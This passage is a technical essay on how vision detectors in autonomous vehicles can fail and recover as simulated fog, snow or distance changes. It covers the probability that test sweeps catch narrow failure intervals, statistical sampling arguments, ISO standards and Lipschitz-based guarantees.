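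In shadow, Faster R-CNN first failed at a strength of 0.512 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.038, so on nearly all of the images it failed within a step or two of 0.5. So many different street scenes and photographs are unlikely to have the same breaking point. More likely, the tool's shadow effect changes abruptly at about half strength.

The 28 averages contain no information about recovery because the search stopped at the first failure. If one detector misses a pedestrian only at a strength of 0.125, and another misses the same pedestrian at 0.125 and at every higher strength, both get a first failure coefficient of 0.125. The low figures for snow and shadow could therefore come from detectors that fail early and keep failing, or from detectors that fail over a small range and then work again at higher strengths.

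The first failure coefficient is a conservative limit for a single image, because it means counting every strength above the first failure as unsafe, including any at which the detector recovers. An average of these coefficients is no longer conservative, because the detector can fail on individual images at strengths below it. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from the fog average of 0.70 that Faster R-CNN can be expected to fail in fog above 70%, and that relying on it there can be dangerous. This doesn't show that fog below 70% is safe. If an image without failures counts as 1, a first failure at 0.4 on one image and no failure on another also average 0.70.

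The standard deviation gives some idea of how many images fail earlier. If the first failures followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.184, Faster R-CNN would already fail at or below 0.5 on about 14 of the 100 images. Without that assumption, the same mean and standard deviation could also occur with no such images, or with 45. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe threshold may have to take the standard deviation into account. Subtracting two standard deviations from the fog average leaves 0.33 for Faster R-CNN and 0.06 for YOLOv11s, which would limit YOLOv11s to almost clear air. A limit that holds for every tested image would have to be based on the smallest of the 100 coefficients, and it still might not hold for other images.

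The warning about thicker fog also relies on the severity premise. It holds only if a detector that first fails at 0.70 also fails at 0.80.

### A dip in the lightest snow

Pettersen and Zhu also plotted the detectors' average confidence against the strength of each effect. In fog it declines gradually, as one would expect. In rain it declines with sudden drops at strengths of about 40% and 60%. In snow, the average confidence of all four detectors falls sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then gradually climbs back.

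This is the closest thing in the experiment to a non-monotonic failure. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the sudden drops to the image effects because the drops occur in all the detectors at the same strength, which a weakness in one particular network would not cause.

A tool could produce such a dip. For example, a simple snow effect might multiply the brightness of every pixel below a cut-off by 2.5, up to a maximum of 1, and raise the cut-off as the snow gets heavier. A pedestrian in dark clothing might have a brightness of 0.2 and the road behind a brightness of 0.5.

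| Snow setting | Cut-off | Pedestrian | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| lightest | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| heavier | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the lightest simulated snow, the pedestrian blends into the road, and in heavier snow the pedestrian stands out more than in clear weather. Any detector that relies on brightness would therefore miss the pedestrian in the lightest snow and detect them again in heavier snow. Real snow does not have this effect, so the failure would come from the simulation rather than from a fault in the detector.

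The explanation is plausible, but the simultaneous drop doesn't prove it, because detectors trained on similar pictures can share a weakness, for instance if snow was rare in all of their training sets. A more direct check, which needs no detector, is to measure how much the image changes from each strength to the next. If the first step changes it far more than the later ones, the tool caused the drop. To explain the recovery, the tester would also have to show that the pictures become easier again as the snow gets heavier.

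The rise in the snow curve may also be an artefact of averaging, if the curve averages only the boxes that the detectors still report. Suppose a detector reports ten pedestrians, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.5, and discards boxes below 0.3. Light snow lowers every score by 0.15, so the average falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Heavier snow lowers every score by another 0.10. The five weaker boxes drop to 0.25 and are discarded, while the five stronger ones drop to 0.65. The average confidence of the reported boxes therefore rises from 0.55 to 0.65, even though the detector now misses half of the pedestrians.

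So the snow curve is only weak evidence that detectors recover, though it does give testers a good reason to inspect the tool first. It also shows a good place to look for recoveries. For three of the four detectors, the standard deviation of the snow level at first failure is larger than the average, which suggests that they failed on most images at very low snow levels and on a few at much higher ones. If confidence does rise again after 2.5%, some of those early failures may have been temporary.

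### Why averages fall steadily all the same

Measurements of average accuracy seem to be evidence against recovery at larger perturbations. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) tested four current detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on COCO images with artificial noise, blur, weather and compression at five levels of severity. In the main comparison, each image kept the same type of corruption at all five levels, and the mean average precision of all four detectors fell from each level to the next. When the paper examined types of corruption separately, using YOLOv10, precision fell steadily "for most corruptions", though evidently not for all.

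This result is solid and covers far more images than the 100 in Pettersen and Zhu, but it is compatible with frequent recoveries. As the earlier example of five pedestrians showed, an average can fall at every step even when the detector regains some pedestrians, as long as it loses more than it regains.

Averaging over many pedestrians also hides recoveries that happen at different intensities. Suppose each of 1,000 pedestrians has a failure interval 0.02 wide, placed at random between fog intensities of 0 and 0.5. At almost any intensity in that range, the detector misses about 4% of them, but which ones it misses changes with the intensity. The average detection rate is therefore practically flat at 96%, even though the detector fails and recovers on every pedestrian.

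Mean average precision also hides recoveries because it takes boxes at all confidence levels into account, and Becker and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. If a developer's pass criterion requires a confidence of 0.5, the detector fails when its confidence drops from 0.52 to 0.48 and recovers when it returns to 0.52, but average precision may not change at all. Five severity levels are also few, so even the results for single images would miss a narrow failure interval between two of them.

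Becker and colleagues study a monitor that measures how far an image departs from clean conditions. They make no claim about single objects, and they concede that a larger departure doesn't guarantee worse detection in an individual case. Some degraded images remain easy for detectors, and detectors also fail on some clean ones.

The same caution applies to a fog result from the American standards institute NIST. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had a simulated car approach a stop sign in CARLA at fog densities of 0, 33 and 67%. YOLOv8's confidence fell consistently as the fog thickened, whether the sign was in full view or partly hidden. But each curve averages 81 scenarios that differ in cloud, rain and sun position, and it covers only three fog densities, so it could miss a failure at a density of 10%, for example.

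### Recovery as the car gets closer

The NIST study did find recoveries over distance. Vassilev and colleagues combined five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, an older relative of RT-DETR. They set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, averaged the five scores, and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car reached its stopping distance. In clear weather and with the sign unobstructed, the average rose steadily as the simulated car approached, as one would hope.

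The most striking exception occurred when a human driver in a real car approached a real stop sign at about 10 miles per hour while a person stood partly in front of the sign.

| Distance to the sign | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| about 37 m | near 0, starting to rise |
| 28 m | passes 0.75 |
| 28 to 12 m | mostly high |
| about 10 m | drops from 0.85 to 0.15 |
| about 7 m | back above 0.75 |

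The driver slowed to around 5 miles per hour on the way, so the low stretch must have lasted about one or two seconds, which is too long to be a flicker in a single image.

If the approximate averages are about right, at least one of the five detectors found the sign, lost it and found it again. An average of 0.85 is possible only if all five report the sign. At 0.15, at least two must report nothing, since four scores of 0.20 or more would give a higher average. Once the average is back above 0.75, at most one can still be missing the sign. A less extreme dip and recovery could have occurred without any single detector recovering, if one lost the sign for good just before another picked it up.

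If a greater distance counts as more severe, this is a non-monotonic failure, because the detector misses the sign at 10 metres and finds it at 12. However, the car's movement also changed how much of the sign was hidden. The person in front of the sign may have covered more of it at 10 metres than at 12 or 7, in which case the detector failed when the task was hardest. To separate the effect of distance from that of occlusion, a tester would have to keep the hidden fraction of the sign constant, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a road.

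In the simulator, Vassilev and colleagues found dips in confidence even when no person or vehicle blocked the sign. In one such run, the weather was clear and the sign's colour, texture and contrast were altered. Average confidence was around 0.65 at distances from 44 to 35 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres, and rose to about 0.70 at 23 metres. It fell again to 0.42 at 17 metres and became reliably high only at about 8 metres. The five detectors agreed closely at 32 metres, so a single outlier did not cause the low average there. Another run, at night in heavy rain with an ambulance hiding part of the sign, had a milder dip, from 0.68 at 17 metres to 0.55 at 14 metres, and confidence passed 0.75 a metre later.

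These runs show that recovery over distance happens with current detectors, both in simulation and on a real road, but they don't show how often. Vassilev and colleagues chose a handful of cases from 2,028 simulated scenarios to illustrate poor performance, and they reported only two cases of driving the real car past the sign. In the other real-car case, at 25 miles per hour, the detectors found the sign very late but didn't lose it afterward. The simulations also left out motion blur and simplified the weather.

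Pettersen and Zhu, Vassilev and colleagues, and Becker and colleagues do not report how many objects a detector misses at one intensity and finds at a higher one. Counting them would take little computation. Testing four detectors on 100 images with seven effects at 41 intensities, without stopping at the first failure, would take 114,800 detector runs, or a little over three hours at ten images a second. Pettersen and Zhu had already generated the images.

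### Earlier results on rotated and shifted images

Earlier evidence that a network can fail, recover and fail again along one parameter comes from image classifiers, which only name what is in a picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their size. They compared several ways of finding a rotation and shift that would make the classifier fail. One was a grid search, which tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image. Another was a gradient search, which starts at a random point and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest.

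The table gives the percentage of images the classifier still got right after each kind of attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR10 contains tiny pictures, and ImageNet contains ordinary photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random change | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
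| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search for the worst rotation and shift achieved no more than a single random change. If the error simply grew with the size of the rotation and shift, the search would have climbed to the edge of the permitted range and found the worst cases there. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error against rotation and shift for a few images and found many local maxima, small peaks surrounded by lower error, where the search gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the search no direction to follow.

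They also marked, for 50 images at a time, which angles made the classifier fail, and describe the set of these angles as "nonconvex and not contiguous". This alone is weak evidence that the classifier recovers at larger rotations, because a classifier that fails beyond 20 degrees in both directions also has two separate failure intervals, even though its failures are monotonic in the size of the rotation. The many local maxima are better evidence, since a steadily growing error would not produce them.

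Rotating a picture also pushes its corners out of the frame, which could explain some failures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black margin around each image, wide enough that nothing was lost. The full grid still reduced ImageNet accuracy to 15.4%, so missing corners were not the cause.

In *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, first posted in 2018, Azulay and Weiss found that moving an image by a single pixel could drastically change a classifier's output. As they moved an object across the image step by step, the score for the correct class jumped up and down.

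Both works are good evidence that the smoothness premise fails for classifiers when the image moves slightly. But the networks they tested are several generations old, and none had to locate a pedestrian. More importantly, moving an image is a different kind of change from adding fog, as Azulay and Weiss's explanation of their result makes clear.

### What could make a detector recover

Azulay and Weiss blamed aliasing, the distortion that arises when a pattern is sampled too coarsely. If a row of pixels alternates between dark and bright (0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1), a layer that keeps every second pixel, starting with the first, outputs 0 0 0 0. Shifting the pattern by one pixel changes the output to 1 1 1 1, and shifting it by two restores 0 0 0 0. A network that depended on this output would fail at a shift of one pixel and recover at two. Real layers combine neighbouring pixels before they discard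 any, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Detectors are built similarly. The networks that Becker and colleagues tested halve the resolution five times, so their coarsest layer has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels. The pedestrian from the earlier camera example is 68 pixels tall at 25 metres and 71 pixels tall at 24, and the outline lies differently on this coarse grid with every metre. Aliasing is therefore a plausible cause of the dips over distance, although Vassilev and colleagues did not test it. It explains a recovery in fog poorly, since fog changes the brightness of the pedestrian's outline without moving it. Experiments support the mechanism for classifiers and shifts, but it is still a conjecture for detectors in a driving sweep.

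A detector can fail and then recover as a perturbation grows if its confidence score dips slightly below the threshold and rises again. The threshold alone cannot cause the recovery, because if the confidence of a well-placed box falls steadily, it crosses the threshold once and stays below.

The suppression of overlapping boxes can do more. In the earlier example, a detector proposed one box around the whole pedestrian (IoU 0.80) and another around the upper body (IoU 0.45), and kept whichever had the higher confidence. With slightly more fog than in that example, the first box can win again:

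| Fog intensity | Whole body | Upper body | Box kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.60 | whole body | pass |
| 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.60 | upper body | fail |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.55 | whole body | pass |

The detector fails and then recovers even though neither score rises. The numbers are invented, but the rule for keeping boxes makes this possible whatever the network has learned. How often it happens in practice is unknown.

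Suppressing overlapping boxes was not the main cause of the dip on the real road, because the detectors that don't do it also lost most of their confidence. These were the DETR and RT-DETR models, which made up three of the five detectors. When the average confidence over all five was 0.85, these three must have averaged at least 0.75, even if both YOLO models were completely certain. When the overall average was 0.15, the three can have averaged at most 0.25. A tester can make the same comparison in a fog sweep. If only the detectors with suppression recover, the rule for keeping boxes is probably responsible.

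A gap in the training data is perhaps the most worrying possible explanation, because it would also affect detection in real fog. A training set may contain many clear images and some deliberately collected or generated in heavy fog, but few in light fog. The network could then learn one set of features for clear air and another for heavy fog, and perform badly in light fog. Developers could easily create such a gap. Hsiang and Chen's mildest fog, for example, already had a visibility of 200 metres.

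Test datasets also tend to leave out mild weather. When Becker and colleagues assembled real images of bad weather, they excluded the mild conditions in one dataset and the images with weak signs of rain in another, because these were too hard to separate from normal weather. That made sense for telling clear weather from bad, but a developer who tested a detector only on such a collection would miss a weakness in light fog.

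There is some evidence that training affects robustness, but none that a gap of this kind produces a failure interval. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Pettersen and Zhu found that training on artificial bad weather can make a detector more robust, but that too much of it makes the detector less robust again. That the gap causes the failure interval remains a conjecture until someone trains two copies of a detector, one with light fog and one without, and tests both across the range in fine steps.

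The camera's automatic exposure may also cause a detector to fail in light fog and recover in thicker fog. Many cameras shorten the exposure when too much of the image is white. Light fog in sunshine could brighten the scene to just below that point, so that a pedestrian in pale clothing and the fog behind both appear pure white. Slightly thicker fog would then trigger the shorter exposure and make the outline visible again. This is also a conjecture, and most fog sweeps could not confirm it. If the tester adds fog to a recorded image, as Pettersen and Zhu did, the exposure was already set in clear air and stays the same at every fog intensity.

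## How likely a sweep is to hit a failure interval

A sweep detects a failure interval only if at least one tested value lies inside it. For a single parameter, the chance of this depends only on the width of the interval and the step between tests.

### One parameter

Suppose a tester raises fog intensity in steps of h and starts at a random offset u between 0 and h, so the tests are at u, u + h, u + 2h and so on. For one pedestrian, the detector fails on an interval of width w. If w is at least h, the interval can't fit between two neighbouring tests, and the sweep is certain to hit it. If w is smaller, only some offsets put a test inside the interval. As u runs from 0 to h, the tests together pass over every intensity exactly once, so those offsets add up to a length of w out of h. The chance of a hit is therefore

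P(hit) = min(1, w/h)

For an interval 0.02 wide in a fog range from 0 to 0.5, this gives:

| Step | Tests | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.025 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 25 | 100% |

The failure interval in the running example, from 0.126 to 0.146, is 0.02 wide, so a randomly placed grid with steps of 0.025 has an 80% chance of hitting it. The usual grid starts at 0 and misses the interval because it tests 0.125 and then 0.150, as in the linear search described earlier. Repeating the same sweep would miss it again, but shifting every test up by 0.01 would put one at 0.135, inside the interval.

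Environmental scientists use the same calculation to search for contaminated ground. *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection* (Sego and Wilson, 2007) explains it for a circular hot spot and samples on a square grid. A sample hits the hot spot if the circle's centre lies within one radius of the sample, so the chance of a hit is the share of a grid square that lies within one radius of a corner. For a radius of 0.48 times the grid spacing, that share is π × 0.48², or 72%.

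PNNL's *Detecting Hot Spots*, a help page for sampling software from an American national laboratory, lists the method's assumptions, including that the grid starts at a random place, that a hot spot is equally likely to be anywhere, and that a sample taken inside a hot spot always detects it. The second assumption is doubtful for fog, since a gap in the training data, for instance, could concentrate the failures in light fog. A random start makes that assumption unnecessary, because the chance of hitting the failure interval is then w/h wherever the interval lies.

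Nobody knows w before the test, so the formula is more useful for bounding w from the results. If every test in a sweep with step h passes, the detector has no failure interval wider than h between the first test and the last. This bound doesn't depend on probability, but it applies only to that image and those settings of the other parameters. It is also weak when h is large. A detector could pass at 0.1 and 0.2 but fail almost everywhere between them, which on the calibrated scale is nearly every visibility between 500 and 250 metres.

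The width also depends on the scale. The interval in the running example covers about 55 metres of visibility, so a tester who changes visibility in steps of 50 metres is certain to hit it. An interval with the same width in intensity, from 0.40 to 0.42, covers only about 6 metres of visibility, and the same tester would probably miss it.

A test inside the interval can still pass if sensor noise or random fog patches change the result from run to run. Sego and Wilson account for this with a false-negative rate η, the probability that a sample in a hot spot (here, the failure interval) fails to reveal it. If k independent samples hit the hot spot, the probability that at least one reveals it is 1 − η^k. Suppose the detector fails in 70% of runs inside the interval, so η is 0.3. With steps of 0.02, one test hits the interval and has a 70% chance of revealing it. With steps of 0.01, two tests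 hit it, and the chance rises to 91%. Running every test twice at steps of 0.02 also gives 91%, provided the seed changes between runs. With steps of 0.05, the chance that any test hits the interval is only 40%, so the chance of revealing it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and repeating the tests cannot raise this above 40%.

### Several parameters on a grid

Suppose the detector fails only in a narrow range of fog, and only when the sun's elevation and the pedestrian's clothing brightness also lie in narrow ranges. If each range is 40% as wide as the step for its parameter, and the grid has an independent random offset in each direction, the chances multiply:

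0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

With ten levels per parameter, the tester has run 1,000 tests for this 6.4% chance.

If the failure depends on fog alone, the same grid has a 40% chance of hitting it. The sun and the clothing make no difference, so either all 100 tests at one fog level fail or none of the 1,000 do. The grid is wasteful in this case because its 1,000 tests cover only ten fog intensities.

### Random draws

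The tester can instead draw every value at random. If a share p of the parameter space makes the detector fail, one draw misses the failure set with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure interval has width 0.02 in a range of 0.5, each random draw hits it with probability p = 0.04, and 74 draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit. A grid of 25 tests is certain to hit the same interval, while 25 random draws have only a 64% chance because some fall close together and leave gaps elsewhere. Drawing one random value inside each bin is a compromise between the two methods. With ten bins of width 0.05, the interval in the running example lies entirely within one bin, so the chance of a hit is 40%, compared with 34% for ten unrestricted draws.

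A grid is better for a single parameter. With more parameters, the better method depends on how many of them affect the failure. The table compares 1,000 tests of each kind when the failure interval for each parameter that matters is 4% of that parameter's full range, or 40% of the grid step.

| Failure depends on | Share of space | Grid | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4% | 40% | over 99.9% |
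| Fog and sun | 0.16% | 16% | 80% |
| Fog, sun and clothing | 0.0064% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

Bergstra and Bengio (2012) found in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that random trials were also more efficient than a grid for choosing the settings used to train neural networks. The advantage disappears when all the parameters matter. A tester needs a grid with 25 levels per parameter, or 15,625 tests, to be certain of hitting the failure set in the last row, while random drawing takes about 46,800 tests to reach a 95% chance. A developer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect has good reason to prefer random draws, since they do almost as well as the grid in the worst row and far better in the others.

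The value of p also depends on how the tester draws samples. In the invented weather record, 0.7% of all hours have fog between 0.1 and 0.2. If those hours are spread evenly across that range, 0.14% of all hours fall inside the failure interval. A tester who draws from the whole record needs about 2,100 draws for a 95% chance of a hit, instead of 74.

### What a run of passes proves

If all n random draws pass, the same formula limits how large the failure set can be. A detector that fails on a share p of the space passes n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this is below 5%, which leaves

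p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Draws, all passed | Upper limit on p | Total width in a range of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.13 |
| 74 | 4.0% | 0.020 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.0015 |

The limit applies to the total width of all failure intervals. After 74 passes, the detector might still have one interval of 0.02 or twenty of 0.001, anywhere in the range. "95% confidence" means that a detector whose failure intervals total more than the limit would pass all the draws less than 5% of the time, not that this detector is 95% likely to be safe. The calculation requires random draws, so a developer can't apply it to values picked by hand. If a test fails and the engineers retrain the network, they have a new detector and must start counting again.

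ISO 21448 contains the same reasoning for test drives. Its Annex C works through the example of an automatic emergency brake that might brake without cause. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the acceptance criterion in this example comes from traffic statistics. Engineers divide the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions and require unjustified braking to be at least as rare, with a safety factor on top. If A is the permitted number of events per kilometre and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, the car must drive

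τ = −ln(α)/A

kilometres without an event. If one event per million kilometres is acceptable, that is 3 million kilometres. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and it supports the safety argument only if the drives sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios. Three million kilometres in a dry climate prove nothing about fog.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies this kind of statistical argument to neural networks in general. It describes how to estimate the probability that a network violates a robustness requirement and compare it with a critical probability chosen beforehand. The draft leaves the choice of critical probability to the organisation, which must take account of the task and the conditions of use. It calls such methods "not sound", meaning that a good result does not guarantee robustness, although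 the methods can produce counterexamples. The public enquiry on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*).

Suppose a developer sets the critical probability at 1% for fog between 0 and 0.5. A detector that always fails between 0.130 and 0.134 meets the requirement, because it fails on only 0.8% of the range. That may be acceptable for ordinary noise, but if a car drives through fog of this density for twenty minutes, its detector fails the whole time. The critical probability therefore has to apply to each condition that can persist. The draft allows this by letting the tester divide the domain into regions with their own thresholds.

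### Chosen scenarios or driven miles

Sweeps concentrate tests on conditions that may be rare on the road, while test drives encounter conditions as often as they occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, ask which approach leaves the safer vehicle after engineers have fixed what they found. Their model comes from earlier research on software testing. A vehicle fails in a share q of the scenarios that it meets in operation, and all these failures belong to one failure region. If a test hits the region, the engineers remove it completely. After t randomly encountered scenarios, the expected failure probability is

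q(1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, the tester divides the operational design domain into n logical scenarios and runs tᵢ tests in the i-th one. Each of those tests has a probability dᵢ of hitting the region, so the expected failure probability is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × … × (1 − d_n)^t_n

If the failure region is spread evenly over all logical scenarios, every dᵢ has the same value d, and scenario-based testing is better exactly when d is greater than q, that is, when the chosen tests are harder for the vehicle than ordinary driving. If the region lies inside one logical scenario and the tests are divided equally among the scenarios, scenario-based testing is better when that scenario makes up much less than 1/n of operation and worse when it makes up much more.

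The fog example shows how easily the result can reverse. In this example, the logical scenario is "fog from 0.1 to 0.2", which makes up 0.7% of hours. A test in this scenario has a 20% probability of hitting the failure interval, and the tester can run up to 1,000 tests.

| Plan | Tests in this fog | Chance that the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random driving | about 7 | 25% |
| 50 logical scenarios | 20 | 1% |
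| 200 logical scenarios | 5 | 33% |

With 50 logical scenarios, the scenario-based plan is far better than driving at random. With 200 it is worse, because the tester runs too many tests on the 199 scenarios that don't contain the failure interval. A more detailed catalogue of scenarios can therefore make the vehicle less safe if the number of tests doesn't also grow.

The assumption of a perfect repair fits conventional software better than a network, because retraining a network may shift a failure interval or create another. Zhao and colleagues mention extensions of the original software model to partial repairs but don't work them out for vehicles. The comparison is still a useful warning against judging a test method by the number of failures it finds. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000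 years of operation. Repairing many such faults would hardly make a system more reliable.

A tester can combine the advantages of both approaches by drawing rare conditions more often and correcting for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. In the fog example, drawing evenly from 0 to 0.5 puts 4% of the tests inside the failure interval, although only 0.14% of hours fall there. The tester therefore gives each failure a weight of 0.14/4 = 0.035. If 40 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimated failure rate on the road is 40 × 0.035/1,000, or 0.14%, which matches the share of hours in the interval. The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the weather record. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic, where dangerous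 encounters would otherwise be too rare.

Failure rates estimated with artificial fog also have to match those from real drives. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimated failure rate is very likely to lie within a chosen distance of the real one. In their invented example, 17 of 500 real scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), against 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the two estimates differ by at most 2 percentage points is about 83%, below the required 95%. They point out that matching rates can come from very different failures. A fog tool could therefore pass this check and still put the failure interval in the wrong place.

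### What many images add

A sweep over one image tests the detector on one pedestrian, but developers usually sweep many images. Suppose the detector has a failure interval of width 0.02 on each of ten images, each at an independent random position. With steps of 0.05, the sweep has a 60% chance of missing any one interval and a 0.6¹⁰ chance of missing all ten, so it has a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one.

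On average, the sweep hits the failure interval in four of the ten images. The detector appears to pass throughout on the other six, so the developer learns that such failures exist but not where they all are. The sweep still measures how common they are, because four failures in 100 tests is 4%, the same share of the fog range that each interval occupies. Testing more images is as good as using smaller steps for estimating the total amount of failure.

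Usually only some images will have a failure interval. If a share f of them does, the chance of at least one hit in m images is

1 − (1 − f × w/h)ᵐ

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images and steps of 0.025. If 5% of images had an interval of width 0.02, a full sweep would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one. If such a sweep found no recovery on any image, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of similar images have an interval that wide.

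These figures assume that the intervals' positions are independent across images, which they may not be. If the fog tool changes abruptly at one setting, or the training data lack one density of fog, the intervals will lie in nearly the same place on every image. In the extreme case, if all 100 images had the interval from 0.126 to 0.146, a grid that starts at 0 with steps of 0.025 would miss it on every image.

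The tester can fix this without running more tests by giving each image its own random offset. One image is then tested at 0.003, 0.028, 0.053 and so on, and the next at 0.017, 0.042, 0.067 and so on. Each image has an independent 80% chance of a hit even if all the intervals coincide, so two images give a 96% chance of at least one hit. Using the same round values for every image makes the table tidier but loses this advantage.

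### Limiting the change between two tests

All these calculations leave room for a failure interval that is narrow enough. To exclude one altogether, the tester needs a limit on how fast the detector's confidence can change. Let the threshold be 0.5, and let two neighbouring tests, h apart, give confidences of 0.5 + m₁ and 0.5 + m₂. If confidence changes by at most L per unit of fog intensity, then at a distance x from the first test it is at least 0.5 + m₁ − Lx and also at least 0.5 + m₂ − L(h − x). The lowest value that both conditions allow is where the two lines cross:

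0.5 + (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2

This stays above the threshold if

L < (m₁ + m₂)/h

If the detector has a confidence of 0.9 at every grid point, each margin is 0.4. With a step of 0.05, no failure lies between the points if confidence changes by less than 0.8/0.05 = 16 per unit of fog intensity, or 0.16 for each 0.01. Smaller margins make the condition stricter. With confidences of 0.62 at 0.10 and 0.52 at 0.15, the rate of change would have to be below 2.8. The shallow dip described earlier, from 0.62 at 0.10 to 0.5 at 0.126, has a slope of 4.6, which is above that limit, so the tester could not have excluded it.

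L can't be determined from the sweep itself. If ten tests all return a confidence of 0.9, the measured slope between them is zero, yet confidence could drop to 0.3 and recover between any two neighboring tests. A much finer sweep on a few images shows which slopes are typical, but another image may have a steeper one, so a proof that L bounds the slope has to be based on the network itself.

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant. For a network, it is the largest factor by which a change in the input can be magnified. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but often one too high to be useful. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, even if the network never magnifies a change in a real image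 by nearly that much.

Lébé and colleagues therefore built a detector whose layers are limited from the start. They modified SSD, an older single-stage detector, so that nearly every layer leading to the class scores has a constant of 1. This made the detector more robust to deliberately disturbed images. When both detectors were trained on such images, the modified one's average precision under unfamiliar attacks was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary SSD.

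Even a constant of 1 does not by itself give a limit of 16, because the constant applies to the total change in the image, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An image of 300 by 300 pixels with three colour values each has 270,000 numbers. If fog changes each of them by 0.01 for every 0.01 of intensity, the whole image changes by √270,000, or about 520, per unit of intensity. Assuming that the constant of 1 holds for the confidence itself, L is 520, and with margins of 0.4 the step has to be below 0.0015. Covering the range from 0 to 0.5 then takes about 325 tests, or half a minute at ten images a second. With a constant of 20, it would take 6,500 tests and eleven minutes. Computing time is therefore manageable for a single pedestrian, and the main obstacle is the lack of a proven constant for the detectors that developers actually use.

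In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) added artificial haze to photographs and calculated how strongly networks respond to small changes in each image. The factor was between 1 and 3.5 for a network that removes haze, and nearly ten times as large for the detector YOLOv8. These measurements don't prove an upper limit, because they come from individual images and the response may be steeper for a slightly different image. They also refer to the most harmful possible change in the image, which is usually not the change that haze makes, so they probably overstate the effect of haze at the measured images.

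Most current detectors are also hard to limit in the way LipSSD is. Lébé and colleagues left out transformer-based detectors, such as DETR, because limiting attention layers is still an open problem, and they found parts of YOLO and Faster R-CNN harder to control than SSD. Nearly all the detectors in the experiments described earlier belong to these families.

Confidence is also only half of the pass criterion. LipSSD doesn't limit how fast the output of its box-position layers can change, and it leaves the suppression of overlapping boxes unchanged. Lébé and colleagues offer no guarantee for the finished detections and explain that the matching, suppression and positioning of boxes make one hard to obtain. Even when confidence is limited, suppression can make the detector keep a bad box between two tests where it kept a good one. If the good box leads the bad one by 0.01 at two tests 0.05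 apart, and both scores can change at a rate of L, the lead can vanish halfway between them unless L is below 0.2. A margin of 0.4 above the threshold doesn't prevent this, because the bad box would also have acceptable confidence.

Assessors may still want to draw a general conclusion from separate passes. For each driving skill, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, Liu and colleagues run several test cases of varying risk, record whether each one ends in a crash, and use the results as a baseline assessment of the vehicle's competence. They assume that the vehicle is functionally sufficient, so they are judging its driving decisions, on which small changes in speed or distance often have small effects. But a developer who wanted to count a pass at a fog intensity of 0.1 as a pass at every intensity from 0.075 to 0.125 would have to justify that range for the detector, and would again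 need to find L.

Statistical methods can estimate a local Lipschitz constant from samples. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends using such an estimate to compare the robustness of different models, but not to assess a single model in absolute terms. A developer could use it to choose the smoother of two detectors, but not to conclude that the untested values between the points of a fog sweep are safe.

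## Methods that do not assume monotonic failure

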